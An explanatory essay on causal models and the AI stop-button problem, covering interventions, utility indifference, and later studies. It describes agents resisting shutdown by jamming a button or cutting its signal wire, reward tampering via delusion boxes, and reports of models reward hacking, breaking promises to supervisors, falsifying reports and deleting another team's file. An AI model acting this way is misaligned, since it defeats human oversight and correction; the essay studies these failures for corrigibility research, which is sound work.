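# Agents whose causal models contain variables that no physical mechanism sets

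## Causal models, interventions and the stop-button problem

A causal model is a mathematical description of what depends on what. It consists of a set of variables, with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. Scientists use such models to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system. Some proposed designs for AI agents use them for planning, but the agent plans as if the value of one variable, usually the state of its own stop button, came from outside the world and not from any process within it. In fact, a person decides whether to press that button and has reasons for the decision. The designs are meant to produce a machine that people can switch off and that will neither resist this nor try to bring it about. However, it is unclear what an objective refers to when it mentions a button that nothing presses.

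### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the machinery with a gas grill. The variables include the gas knob (from 0 for off to 3 for high), the gas level, the igniter, the flame and how well done the meat is. Three of the variables have rules:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

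Such a rule, or the physical process it describes, is the variable's mechanism. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the list into a causal graph. The knob and the igniter have no rule, so they are exogenous, which means the modeller supplies their values from outside. A hand turns the knob, but the model doesn't include the hand.

An intervention overrides one mechanism and leaves the others alone. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter on and meat on the grill, the rules give a high flame and well-done meat. To find out what a low flame would do, we replace the rule for the flame with flame = 1 and solve again. The meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, since changing the flame doesn't affect its causes. This intervention is usually written do(flame = 1), a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On a real grill, someone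 might carry it out with kerosene and a match. Philosophers disagree about what has to happen in the world for a change to count as an intervention, but their disagreement doesn't affect the calculation.

A causal model's rules matter as well as its values, because two models can match the actual state of a system and still predict different results from an intervention. Pearl (2021) shows this in *Turing Award Lecture* with a spring whose length Y is twice the weight X that hangs from it, where the weight is 1. The equations Y = 2X and X = 1 describe the spring. The equations X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1 also seem to describe it, since they have the same solution. Raising the weight to 3 replaces X = 1 in the first pair, which gives the correct length of 6. In the second pair it replaces X = Y/2, which gives an incorrect length of 4.

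### Seeing a press and setting one

Conditioning on X = x means learning that X has the value x while every mechanism stays in place. This gives evidence about the causes of X as well as its effects. In Pearl's standard example, someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is probably dry and rain is unlikely, whereas someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about rain.

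The same contrast applies to a stop button. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a human wants an AI stopped. The human presses the button with probability 0.9 if they want the AI stopped, and with probability 0.01 if they don't, say by accident. The causal graph has a single arrow, from what the human wants to the button. Multiplying these probabilities gives the middle column below. The right-hand column gives the probabilities after an intervention that sets the button to "pressed".

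| | Mechanisms in place | Under do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants a stop, button pressed | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Human wants a stop, button not pressed | 0.01 | 0 |
| Human wants no stop, button pressed | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Human wants no stop, button not pressed | 0.891 | 0 |

An agent that sees a press discards the two rows in which the button is not pressed and rescales the other two. The probability that the human wants a stop rises from 0.1 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or about 0.91, so a press is strong evidence. Under do(pressed) the probability stays at 0.1, because the button is pressed regardless of what the human wants.

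The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that do(X = x) "is not an event in the original probability space", as the table shows. Conditioning keeps some of the probabilities in the middle column and rescales them, but no rescaling of that column produces the right-hand one. The unwanted press is the rarest of the four cases in the middle column and by far the most common in the right-hand column. An agent that uses the right-hand column therefore plans mostly for a case that occurs less than 1% of the time.

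This affects decisions through expected utility. A plan's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the numbers that a utility function assigns to its possible outcomes. A plan worth 10 if the human wants a stop and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of about 9.1 after an observed press, but only 1 under do(button = pressed). An objective that scores plans under the intervention, by a quantity such as E[U | do(button = pressed)], is a causal counterfactual objective.

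Philosophers have long used expected utility under an intervention in the theory of rational choice. The encyclopedia's example is Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. It makes her eat bananas, which she enjoys, and it also gives her migraines, which are twenty times as bad as a banana is good. If she conditions on eating a banana, a migraine becomes likely, and the expected utility of eating is about −12, against −2.4 for not eating. If she treats eating as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whether or not she eats, and the expected utility is −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for not eating. Many philosophers think the second answer is right, because the banana does not cause the migraine. The stop button differs from this example in that somebody other than the agent sets it.

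### The stop-button problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the stop-button problem its standard form in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did and acts again. The model uses two utility functions: U_N, for normal work, is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals, and U_S rewards shutting down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the pair as "normal behavior" and "abort and suspend to disk", where the second means halting current tasks with as little further impact as possible and then becoming inactive.

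The task is to combine the two into one function U that meets five requirements. U must give the agent reason to shut down after a press, but no reason to prevent a press and no reason to cause one. It must favour building further agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N. Thornley (2024) gives a shorter version in *The shutdown problem*, where the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

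The obvious combination is to use U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is. Let p be the probability of a press, v the utility that the agent can expect if the button stays up, and c the utility of shutting down after a press. Then

expected utility = (1 − p) · v + p · c

and every bit of probability that the agent moves from "pressed" to "not pressed" changes the total in proportion to v − c. Unless the two are equal, the agent gains by controlling the button. In the example above a press has probability 0.099. Let v be 10 and c be 0. Leaving the button alone is worth 9.01. Jamming it, at a cost of 0.5 in lost work, is worth 9.5, so the agent jams it. Raise c to 20, and leaving the button alone is worth about 11 while pressing it is worth 20. Soares and colleagues prove both halves in general: if c is low enough the agent will pay to prevent the press, and if c is high enough it will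 pay to cause it. In the second case an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose, to make the programmers press it.

Choosing c to match v helps, but the range of c that works can be narrow. With a jamming penalty of 0.5, any c between about 4.95 and 10 removes the temptation in both directions. With a penalty of only 0.01, c has to lie between about 9.9 and 10. The value of v also changes over time. For example, an agent that starts out balanced and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a press than before.

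None of this requires the agent to maximise expected utility. Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where the choice affects only how likely the press is. Under some fairly mild conditions on its preferences, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers a press. One of those conditions is that the agent doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself, and a designer could try to build an agent that does. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for tampering would be enough, because an agent with a reason to get round its overseers would look for ways that the penalty doesn't cover.

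They examine a different remedy, due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong, which keeps the two cases in balance automatically. For each first action a, it adds a correction to U_S:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

If the button is pressed, the correction gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press. Both cases then have the same expected utility, so the agent picks the action with the highest E[U_N | no press; a]. It will not give up any of that value to make a press more or less likely.

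This expression conditions on there being no press, and an agent can exploit that. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely and only ensures that bad news comes with a press. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news" and suggest that "some form of counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might fix it, but they leave the details for later.

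Replacing "given no press" with do(not pressed) appealed to people because the button then stays up whatever the arm does, the coin lands heads half the time, and both plans score 5. If building the arm lowers the score at all, the agent will not build it. Two later proposals, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* and *A shutdown problem proposal*, use interventions on the button in their objectives for similar reasons.

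Soares and colleagues found a second fault in the correction term and thought it harder to repair. An agent that writes control software for heavy machinery will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command, because the correction compensates it for everything it would lose under U_S. This violates the fourth requirement, and replacing conditioning with intervention does not obviously help.

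Researchers are still working on the problem more than a decade later, and *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests how AI models respond to shutdown requests in the middle of a task, starts from it. There has been some progress on the theory. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all the criteria of the 2015 paper across a broad class of environments. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs goals that satisfy four of the five requirements, with an extension for agents that build other agents. The two results are compatible because Hudson's agent considers only the reward for its present action, rather than maximising a sum over time. That reward is a prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates to its goals.

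Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how dangerous the problem is. Thorstad answers the usual argument, that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, by pointing out that an agent can have many goals at once and that some of them, such as respect for what people prefer, may count in favour of accepting a shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the case for catastrophe needs further assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them. That seems right, but it concerns only the size of the danger, and a designer who puts do(pressed) into an objective still has to know what the expression stands for.

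### What the objective is about

In the model, do(pressed) means deleting the rule that connects the human's wishes to the button, setting the button to "pressed", and calculating the result. In the world, that connection is a person who can press the button, and nobody removes it. In the gas knob example, for convenience, the modeller left out the hand that turns the knob. The stop-button agent, by contrast, may have a detailed and accurate model of the human, including how likely the human is to press the button and why, but it sets that knowledge aside when it plans.

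Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, considers a related problem with variables that no experimenter can set directly, such as obesity. A quantity like E[Y | do(x)] is well defined in the model, but a model can have well-defined properties that are not features of the world, such as having a prime number of variables. Pearl argues that the quantity is informative about reality because it constrains predictions about interventions that people can carry out, and that experiments can test it indirectly. This is a good justification for a scientist, who needs do(x) to make predictions, but it is less clear that it applies to the agent, which ranks its plans by do(pressed) and may never use the expression to predict anything. The button, unlike obesity, is easy to set, since anyone nearby can press it. However, an ordinary press comes with that person's reasons, which do(pressed)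 leaves out.

Nine-tenths of the probability under do(pressed) falls on cases where the button goes down and the human does not want a stop. In those cases, a finger may have slipped, a wire may have shorted, or a hidden spring may have pulled the button down. The two-variable model does not distinguish these causes, but the difference matters for a plan that depends on what the human does next. Someone whose finger slipped knows what happened, while someone who finds the button down for no apparent reason may send for an engineer. It is also unclear whether "pressed" refers to the button moving, a circuit closing or a signal arriving in the agent's memory, and something could force any one of these without the others.

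*A shutdown problem proposal* lists among its unsolved difficulties whether the agent's notion of "pressed" matches the operator's and whether the intervention falls on the thing the designers had in mind. Philosophers of causation face a general version of this question, because a causal model is only mathematics until someone interprets it. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald asks what makes an interpreted model apt. An interpretation of the stop-button model would have to settle which physical thing the variable stands for and which events, if any, count as setting it from outside.

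## The sensor reading, the event in the world and the variable in the model

"Button pressed" can refer to three things. The first is an event in the world, in which the button goes down and closes a circuit. The second is a sensor reading, the signal that travels along a wire to the agent and serves as its evidence of the event. The third is a variable in the agent's causal model that takes the value "pressed" or "not pressed" and that the designers intend to stand for the event. When everything works, the three agree, and nobody needs to specify which one an objective refers to.

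The sensor reading and the event can also differ. A false signal fed into the wire gives the agent a reading when nobody has pressed the button, and if someone cuts the wire and then presses the button, the agent gets no reading. The variable can differ from the reading too. An agent that hears the button click may set the variable to "pressed" although no signal has arrived, and an agent that knows its wiring is faulty may leave it at "not pressed" when a signal does arrive. In a calculation with do(pressed), the variable can differ from both the reading and the event. The intervention changes only the model, so the variable has the value "pressed" while the agent believes, correctly, that the button is up and the wire carries no signal.

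### What the agent has reason to tamper with

If an agent does worse when "button pressed" is true, its response depends on whether its goal is about the sensor reading, the event in the world or the variable in its model.

| Goal attached to | What it does about the button | What it does about the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Ignores it, once it controls the signal | Cuts it, or feeds in a constant "not pressed" |
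| World event | Guards it or jams it | Keeps it working, to learn of any press |
| Model variable, with do(not pressed) in the objective | Nothing, because no action changes the variable | Nothing, unless the signal affects its work in some other way |

Accurate sensors are useful to an agent with a goal about the event, because a false "not pressed" reading doesn't help it achieve that goal. The last row depends on the intervention do(not pressed), in which the objective supplies the variable's value itself, so the agent gains nothing by overwriting its memory. If the objective instead took the variable's current value from the agent's memory, the agent could do well by overwriting it.

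The exception in the last row matters because a causal model can contain both the reading and the event. In the earlier example, the human wants a stop with probability 0.1 and the button goes down with probability 0.099. The model can also include a variable for the signal, which arrives with probability 0.99 if the button is down and 0.001 if it is up. The graph then runs from the human's wishes to the button and from the button to the signal.

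| | Human wants a stop | Button is down | Signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| After observing a signal | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Under do(button = pressed) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Under do(signal = pressed) | 0.1 | 0.099 | 1 |

An agent that plans under do(signal = pressed) is mostly planning for a false alarm, in which the button is still up and anyone who looks can see that. Under do(button = pressed), the button is down.

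The choice also affects whether the agent leaves the wire alone. Suppose its normal work has a utility of 10, but a signal makes it stop and reduces this to 0. Its objective is E[U_N | do(button = not pressed)], where U_N is the utility function for normal work. This intervention removes only the human's influence on the button, so the agent still expects a false alarm with probability 0.001. Leaving the wire alone therefore has an expected utility of 9.99. Cutting it prevents false alarms but reduces utility by 0.005, which gives 9.995, so the agent cuts it. People can still press the button in the real world, but the signal will no longer reach the agent.

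If the designer puts the intervention on the signal, the score no longer depends on whether the wire is intact, and the agent has no reason to use resources to cut it. An agent can therefore be indifferent to the button without being indifferent to everything that people would call the stop button. The AI researcher Koen Holtman makes an even finer distinction, between the signal at an agent's input terminal and the atoms that make up the terminal.

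### The lighter, the tape and the new display

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, describe the same ambiguity in a room with two air conditioners. Two of their model's three variables are the air conditioners' settings, as someone copies them into a spreadsheet at eight in the morning. The third, T, is the reading of a room thermometer at noon. They suggest that in practice do(T = t) could mean holding a lighter next to the thermometer shortly before noon, taping the needle in place, or replacing the thermometer with a digital one whose display has zero-digit precision.

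None of these warms the room, but all three act on the reading, so they count if T means the reading and not if it means the room's temperature. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Rischel and Weichwald themselves use T for the temperature in a later example with two air conditioners.

Of the three methods, only the tape fixes the reading and ends its dependence on the air conditioners, as do(T = 30) does in the model. With the lighter, the thermometer works normally and measures the hot air around it, so it will still show a little less in a cold room than in a warm one. A display that rounds to whole degrees turns 21.37 into 21 but still follows the room's temperature, so nobody could use it to get a reading of 30 on a cold day.

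The three-variable model doesn't show these differences, because nothing in it depends on T, so it always predicts that the air conditioners keep their usual settings. The differences appear when the model also includes a person who opens the window when the thermometer reads above 28, and a bar of chocolate on the desk. Taping the needle at 30 makes the person open the window but leaves the chocolate solid, while a heater that brings the room to 30 may also melt the chocolate. The effect of a lighter is gone by the next day, but the taped needle still points to 30.

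Rischel and Weichwald call it "problematic and unrealistic" that a model's predictions usually don't depend on how people carry out an intervention. To fix this, they require the modeller to state which measurements give the variables their values and which physical manipulations correspond to each intervention.

A technician can make a stop button register as pressed without anyone pressing it, by bridging the contacts behind the button, soldering the line so that it always carries "pressed", or writing "pressed" into the agent's memory. If a model has one variable for the button, the line and the memory, a designer who writes do(pressed) has not specified which of these interventions they mean. The agent may later have to choose between them, if it learns enough about its own wiring to split that variable into several.

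### Why past data may not settle it

While its sensor works, an agent cannot learn from experience whether its goal or its variable refers to the event or to the sensor reading, because the two always agree in its record. The hypothesis that the event counts and the hypothesis that the reading counts predict exactly the same data, so the data do not change their relative probability.

In some designs, the agent's goal is defined by the sensor reading itself. According to the LessWrong wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its reward channel. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) made this possibility precise with a "delusion box", a program d that sits between the environment and the agent. It turns each observation o′ from the environment into the observation the agent receives, d(o′).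 At first d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite d as part of any action.

Their reinforcement learner gets a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let P be the probability that it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and r the average reward that it expects if it doesn't use one. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P · r + (1 − P), which generously allows it a perfect reward in the case where there is no box. Comparing the two, the agent uses the box at the latest when

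P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, it has to be about 67% sure that the box exists.

A second agent has a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Ring and Orseau define the goal by the agent's observations alone, though its designers might think of it as something in the world, such as finding a treasure. Suppose honest work would take ten steps, but a faked sequence of three observations would also satisfy the definition. Then the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. A third agent, which gets utility from predicting its observations correctly, programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

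Of the four agents in the paper, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and observations it has written itself don't help with that.

The delusion box changes the inputs to the reward calculation. An agent might instead change the calculation itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) treats these as separate problems and analyses them with causal diagrams. A stop-button agent could likewise falsify the signal or alter the code that determines what happens when a signal arrives.

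Bill Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. A plan to fake the observations then scores badly, because the agent's model predicts that the plan will not improve the world. The drawback is that an agent with an inaccurate model can fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer. As in the stop-button designs, the goal is defined on a variable in a model, and something still has to connect that variable to the right thing.

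Ring and Orseau's agent starts with a goal about its own inputs. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) instead considers an agent that has to work out its goal from its observations, and argues that these observations are not enough for it to do so, because it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an essay in The Conversation that presents the argument to general readers, describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to the agent, which tries to maximise it. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera image, so the agent has two models of where reward comes from. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different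 number in front of the camera.

Suppose that the agent is 90% confident that its reward is the number on the box, and 10% confident that it is the number the camera sees. The box shows 0.3. A thousand more rewards of 0.3 would leave it 90% confident, because both hypotheses predict them. If it holds a paper with a 1 on it up to the camera, it expects a reward of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, which is better than the 0.3 it gets by doing nothing. The reward turns out to be 1, which refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent cares about what the camera sees.

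Rewards reach the agent through the camera, so no experiment could give it a reward that differs from the camera image. Of the two hypotheses, this test can therefore refute only the one that the designers wanted.

The essay also predicts that a powerful enough agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its camera, leaving none for people. Ring and Orseau reach a related result for a reinforcement learner whose code the environment can alter. Under some conditions, it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The prediction about energy needs extra assumptions about how much power such an agent could gain. The point about the two reward models doesn't, but it does assume that the agent has no strong prior conviction in favour of the box and can run the test without giving up much. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the outcome, including agents that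 care only about the near future and agents that imitate people, but have concerns about each.

An objective like E[U | do(pressed)] doesn't have to be learned from rewards, because a designer can write it down. If the designer also writes the causal model and connects its variables by hand, the argument above barely applies. However, a capable agent would probably learn most of its model from data. If "button pressed" is whatever variable best fits examples that people have labelled, a variable that tracks the signal fits them as well as one that tracks the button.

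The designers could add examples with a cut wire or a false signal, and point a second camera at the button so that the agent can tell when the signal doesn't match the button. This would help because one event that explains both readings is a simpler hypothesis than two readings that happen to agree. But the agent could still learn a variable that means "the camera shows the button down", which a photograph in front of the lens would satisfy.

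### Evidence from current AI systems

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on a large scale, and an automated grader scores the results. The score corresponds to the sensor reading, and a properly completed task is the event it should indicate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. When an agent does this, the score indicates success even though the task was not properly completed.

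It is hard to tell from a model's ordinary behaviour whether it is pursuing the grader's approval or what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that the two kinds of model act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believe about the grader and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

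They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other set the preferences are swapped. The measure is

(rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't)

and a positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The styles are trivial ones, for example single or double quotation marks. In other pairings the opponent is OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a capable model that reads them in a prompt may realise that it is being tested.

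They needed an opponent for the grader because, in their early trials, a model that learned only what one authority wanted would often infer that other authorities wanted it too. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The model conditioned on the new fact, whereas an agent that planned under do(EU law requires this style) would draw no conclusion about the leadership.

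Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 on a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then finish the task only by breaking the promise. These versions came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
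|---|---|---|
| Early in training | broke the promise in 40% of runs | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. So the belief that the grader wanted the task finished had little effect on its behavior, and the belief that the grader rewarded honesty accounted for most of the difference. Results were similar on a second task, which tempts the model to falsify reports.

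The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version Redwood had trained. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results call for caution because the trend over training comes from a single run of one model family and most of the tasks are short. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, and tested whether the method could tell which was which. It mostly could, but in three of four evaluations the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers also acknowledge that what their documents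 call "the grader" may not match any concept the model has, which is a grounding problem within the experiment itself.

The late version of o3 clearly let its honesty depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues changed that belief, a variable inside the model, without changing the real grader, and the model's behaviour changed with it. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, since their definition of reward-seeking covers both. It also doesn't test an objective defined by an intervention, because the retrained model believes the documents, whereas an agent with do(pressed) in its objective plans for a press that it doesn't believe will happen.

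Other recent tests measure how often agents cheat but not why. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

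These rates don't directly measure how many agents pursue a signal. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, which fits that description, but it also counts crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The space was free afterwards, so the reading matched the event, but the agent had ignored something else that people cared about. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses a broad definition, which includes any action outside the permitted scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated.

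An experiment with groups of agents suggests that approval is only part of the explanation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anything from their teammates. Vaid then showed agents a teammate's cheat and changed only its label. Nearly all copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected", which is hard to explain if they wanted only acceptance. Some may have been imitating what they saw.

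Neither Gray Swan nor Vaid tested an agent that plans under an intervention, so their rates don't indicate whether such an agent would leave its stop button and wire alone. To find out, an experimenter would need an agent that plans with an explicit causal model, and a button whose signal can be separated from its movement.

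## What an intervention on a variable can mean

A designer can specify that an objective is about the button rather than the signal without specifying what it means to set the button to "pressed". Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value corresponds to outside the model. Many of their examples come from medicine, where it matters whether "losing weight" or "lowering cholesterol" is one treatment or several.

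### A treatment that someone could apply

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, holds that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. The experiment may be too difficult or unethical to run, but it must make sense to say that the same person or plot of land could have received either treatment. Holland and a fellow statistician, Donald Rubin, had once made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this view, as Greiner recounts in *Causation and Manipulation*.

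This requirement comes from how Holland defines an effect. The effect of a treatment t, compared with an alternative c, on a unit u is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

where Y_t(u) is the outcome if u gets t, and Y_c(u) the outcome if the same u gets c. Nobody can observe both, so at least one term always describes something that did not happen. If u could not have received the other treatment, that term has no meaning.

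Holland tests the idea on three explanations of why a student did well in an exam. If the explanation is that her teacher coached her, we can compare her result with the one she would have had without coaching. If it is that she is a woman, Holland thinks there is only an association, because changing that attribute would make her a different unit. The hard case is the explanation that she studied. An experimenter could prevent her from studying, but that would be imposed on her, like the coaching, whereas the original explanation was about something she chose to do.

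In a 2008 article on obesity, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made the stricter demand that researchers study the effects of diet or exercise rather than the effect of "a body mass index of 20". They consider that effect too vague to estimate because people can reach the index in different ways, and the way they do it may affect how long they live. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) lists exercise, diet, depression, cancer and amputation among the ways to lose weight. Observational studies generally don't record which of these applied to each person. Hernán's practical argument is that policymakers cannot turn an estimate into a programme if it isn't tied to a specific action.

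In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) object to the view that a causal question makes sense only once we know that the intervention is well specified. They illustrate the view with made-up figures. An epidemiologist who accepted it could no longer attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity, but could say that exercise would prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, dieting 50,000, a combination of the two 120,000, and liposuction none. They argue that the same complaint applies to exercise, since boxing and running may affect mortality differently, as may sprinting and middle-distance running, or sprints of 100 and 200 metres. On this view, they argue, we would have to answer an endless series of other questions first.

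They also point out that doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before they had statins to lower it. Defenders of the stricter view reply that an intervention must be well defined, but people need not be able to carry it out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to VanderWeele et al.*, answer that it remains unclear what makes an intervention well defined.

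One way to stop the regress is to allow several versions of a treatment as long as the differences between them don't affect the outcome. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) uses this standard. Blood pressure seems to meet it. Vandenbroucke and colleagues note that drugs with quite different mechanisms lower blood pressure, and that patients generally benefit whichever one they take. The standard is reasonable, but to apply it a researcher must know something about how the versions compare.

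### One cholesterol level, two risks

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) shows how much can go wrong when versions of an intervention differ. In its invented example, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
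| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%. About 48% of the population have heart disease. A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" may reduce the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on whether the treatment changes HDL or LDL. Because a medium total more often comes from high LDL than from high HDL, the rate among people whose total is already medium is 61%, which neither treatment produces.

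A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the drug the researchers happened to use, and another drug with the same target could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines suggest more honest ways to report what a medium total does. A researcher can give the whole range of effects, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the target, or answer "can't tell".

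They then change the example so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a probability of 0.3 at the medium level. How the doctor reaches that level no longer affects the risk of heart disease. It still affects the risk of another disease that HDL causes, which has a probability of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore precise enough to predict the probability of heart disease, but not that of the other disease.

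### An operation on the model

Pearl thinks such examples concern how a variable is changed, not what do(x) means. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he replies to Hernán and Taubman that do(obesity = x) stands for a hypothetical minimal change, not a diet or an operation. The change sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes in the body that respond to obesity. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" raising the fat content of a muscle by 1% without touching anything that people would have to change to get the same result. Someone who wants to know the effect of a particular method can define a separate operator for it.

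Pearl compares obesity to the pressure of a gas, which nobody can change without also changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas. People still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. An earlier version of the reply, UCLA's *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2015), compares denying that obesity has effects of its own to concluding from the imperfections of telescopes that stars don't move.

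Critics also point out that the temperature in a town could hardly have been different unless the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns had been different too. Pearl's calculation holds all of these fixed and changes only the temperature. Such a change may be physically impossible, but its effect is well defined as long as the model specifies how other things respond to temperature.

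This answer works only if the model has the right variables. Pearl accepts that body mass index is a crude measure and that obesity should ideally be represented by a list of many factors. The cholesterol example likewise needs separate variables for HDL and LDL. But a modeller who doesn't know about the two kinds can still write do(total cholesterol = medium) and get a single number from the model, with no warning that anything is missing.

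In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl gives more detailed reasons for using do(x) where nobody can set X. Consider a diet I that affects life expectancy Y only through cholesterol X. In a simple linear model, one unit of the diet changes cholesterol by a, and one unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b, so the effect of the diet is a · b. Nobody can set cholesterol directly, but b is still worth knowing. If it is zero, no diet that works only through cholesterol will help. It also carries over from one diet to another. Suppose that a trial of one diet shows that each 10-point fall in cholesterol adds half a year of life. A second diet that lowers cholesterol by 20 points should then add a year, and researchers can predict this without waiting to see how long its followers live. When the model isn't linear, the corresponding formula is

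E[Y | do(I)] = Σₓ P(x | do(I)) · E[Y | do(x)]

which averages the effects of the different cholesterol levels, weighted by how likely the diet makes each one.

The same quantity helps in deciding whether to look for better ways of controlling X, since it limits how much any of them could achieve through X. If a diet achieves more than this limit, the excess must come from side effects. New technology can also make it possible to manipulate a variable, as Pearl mentions cloud seeding did for rain.

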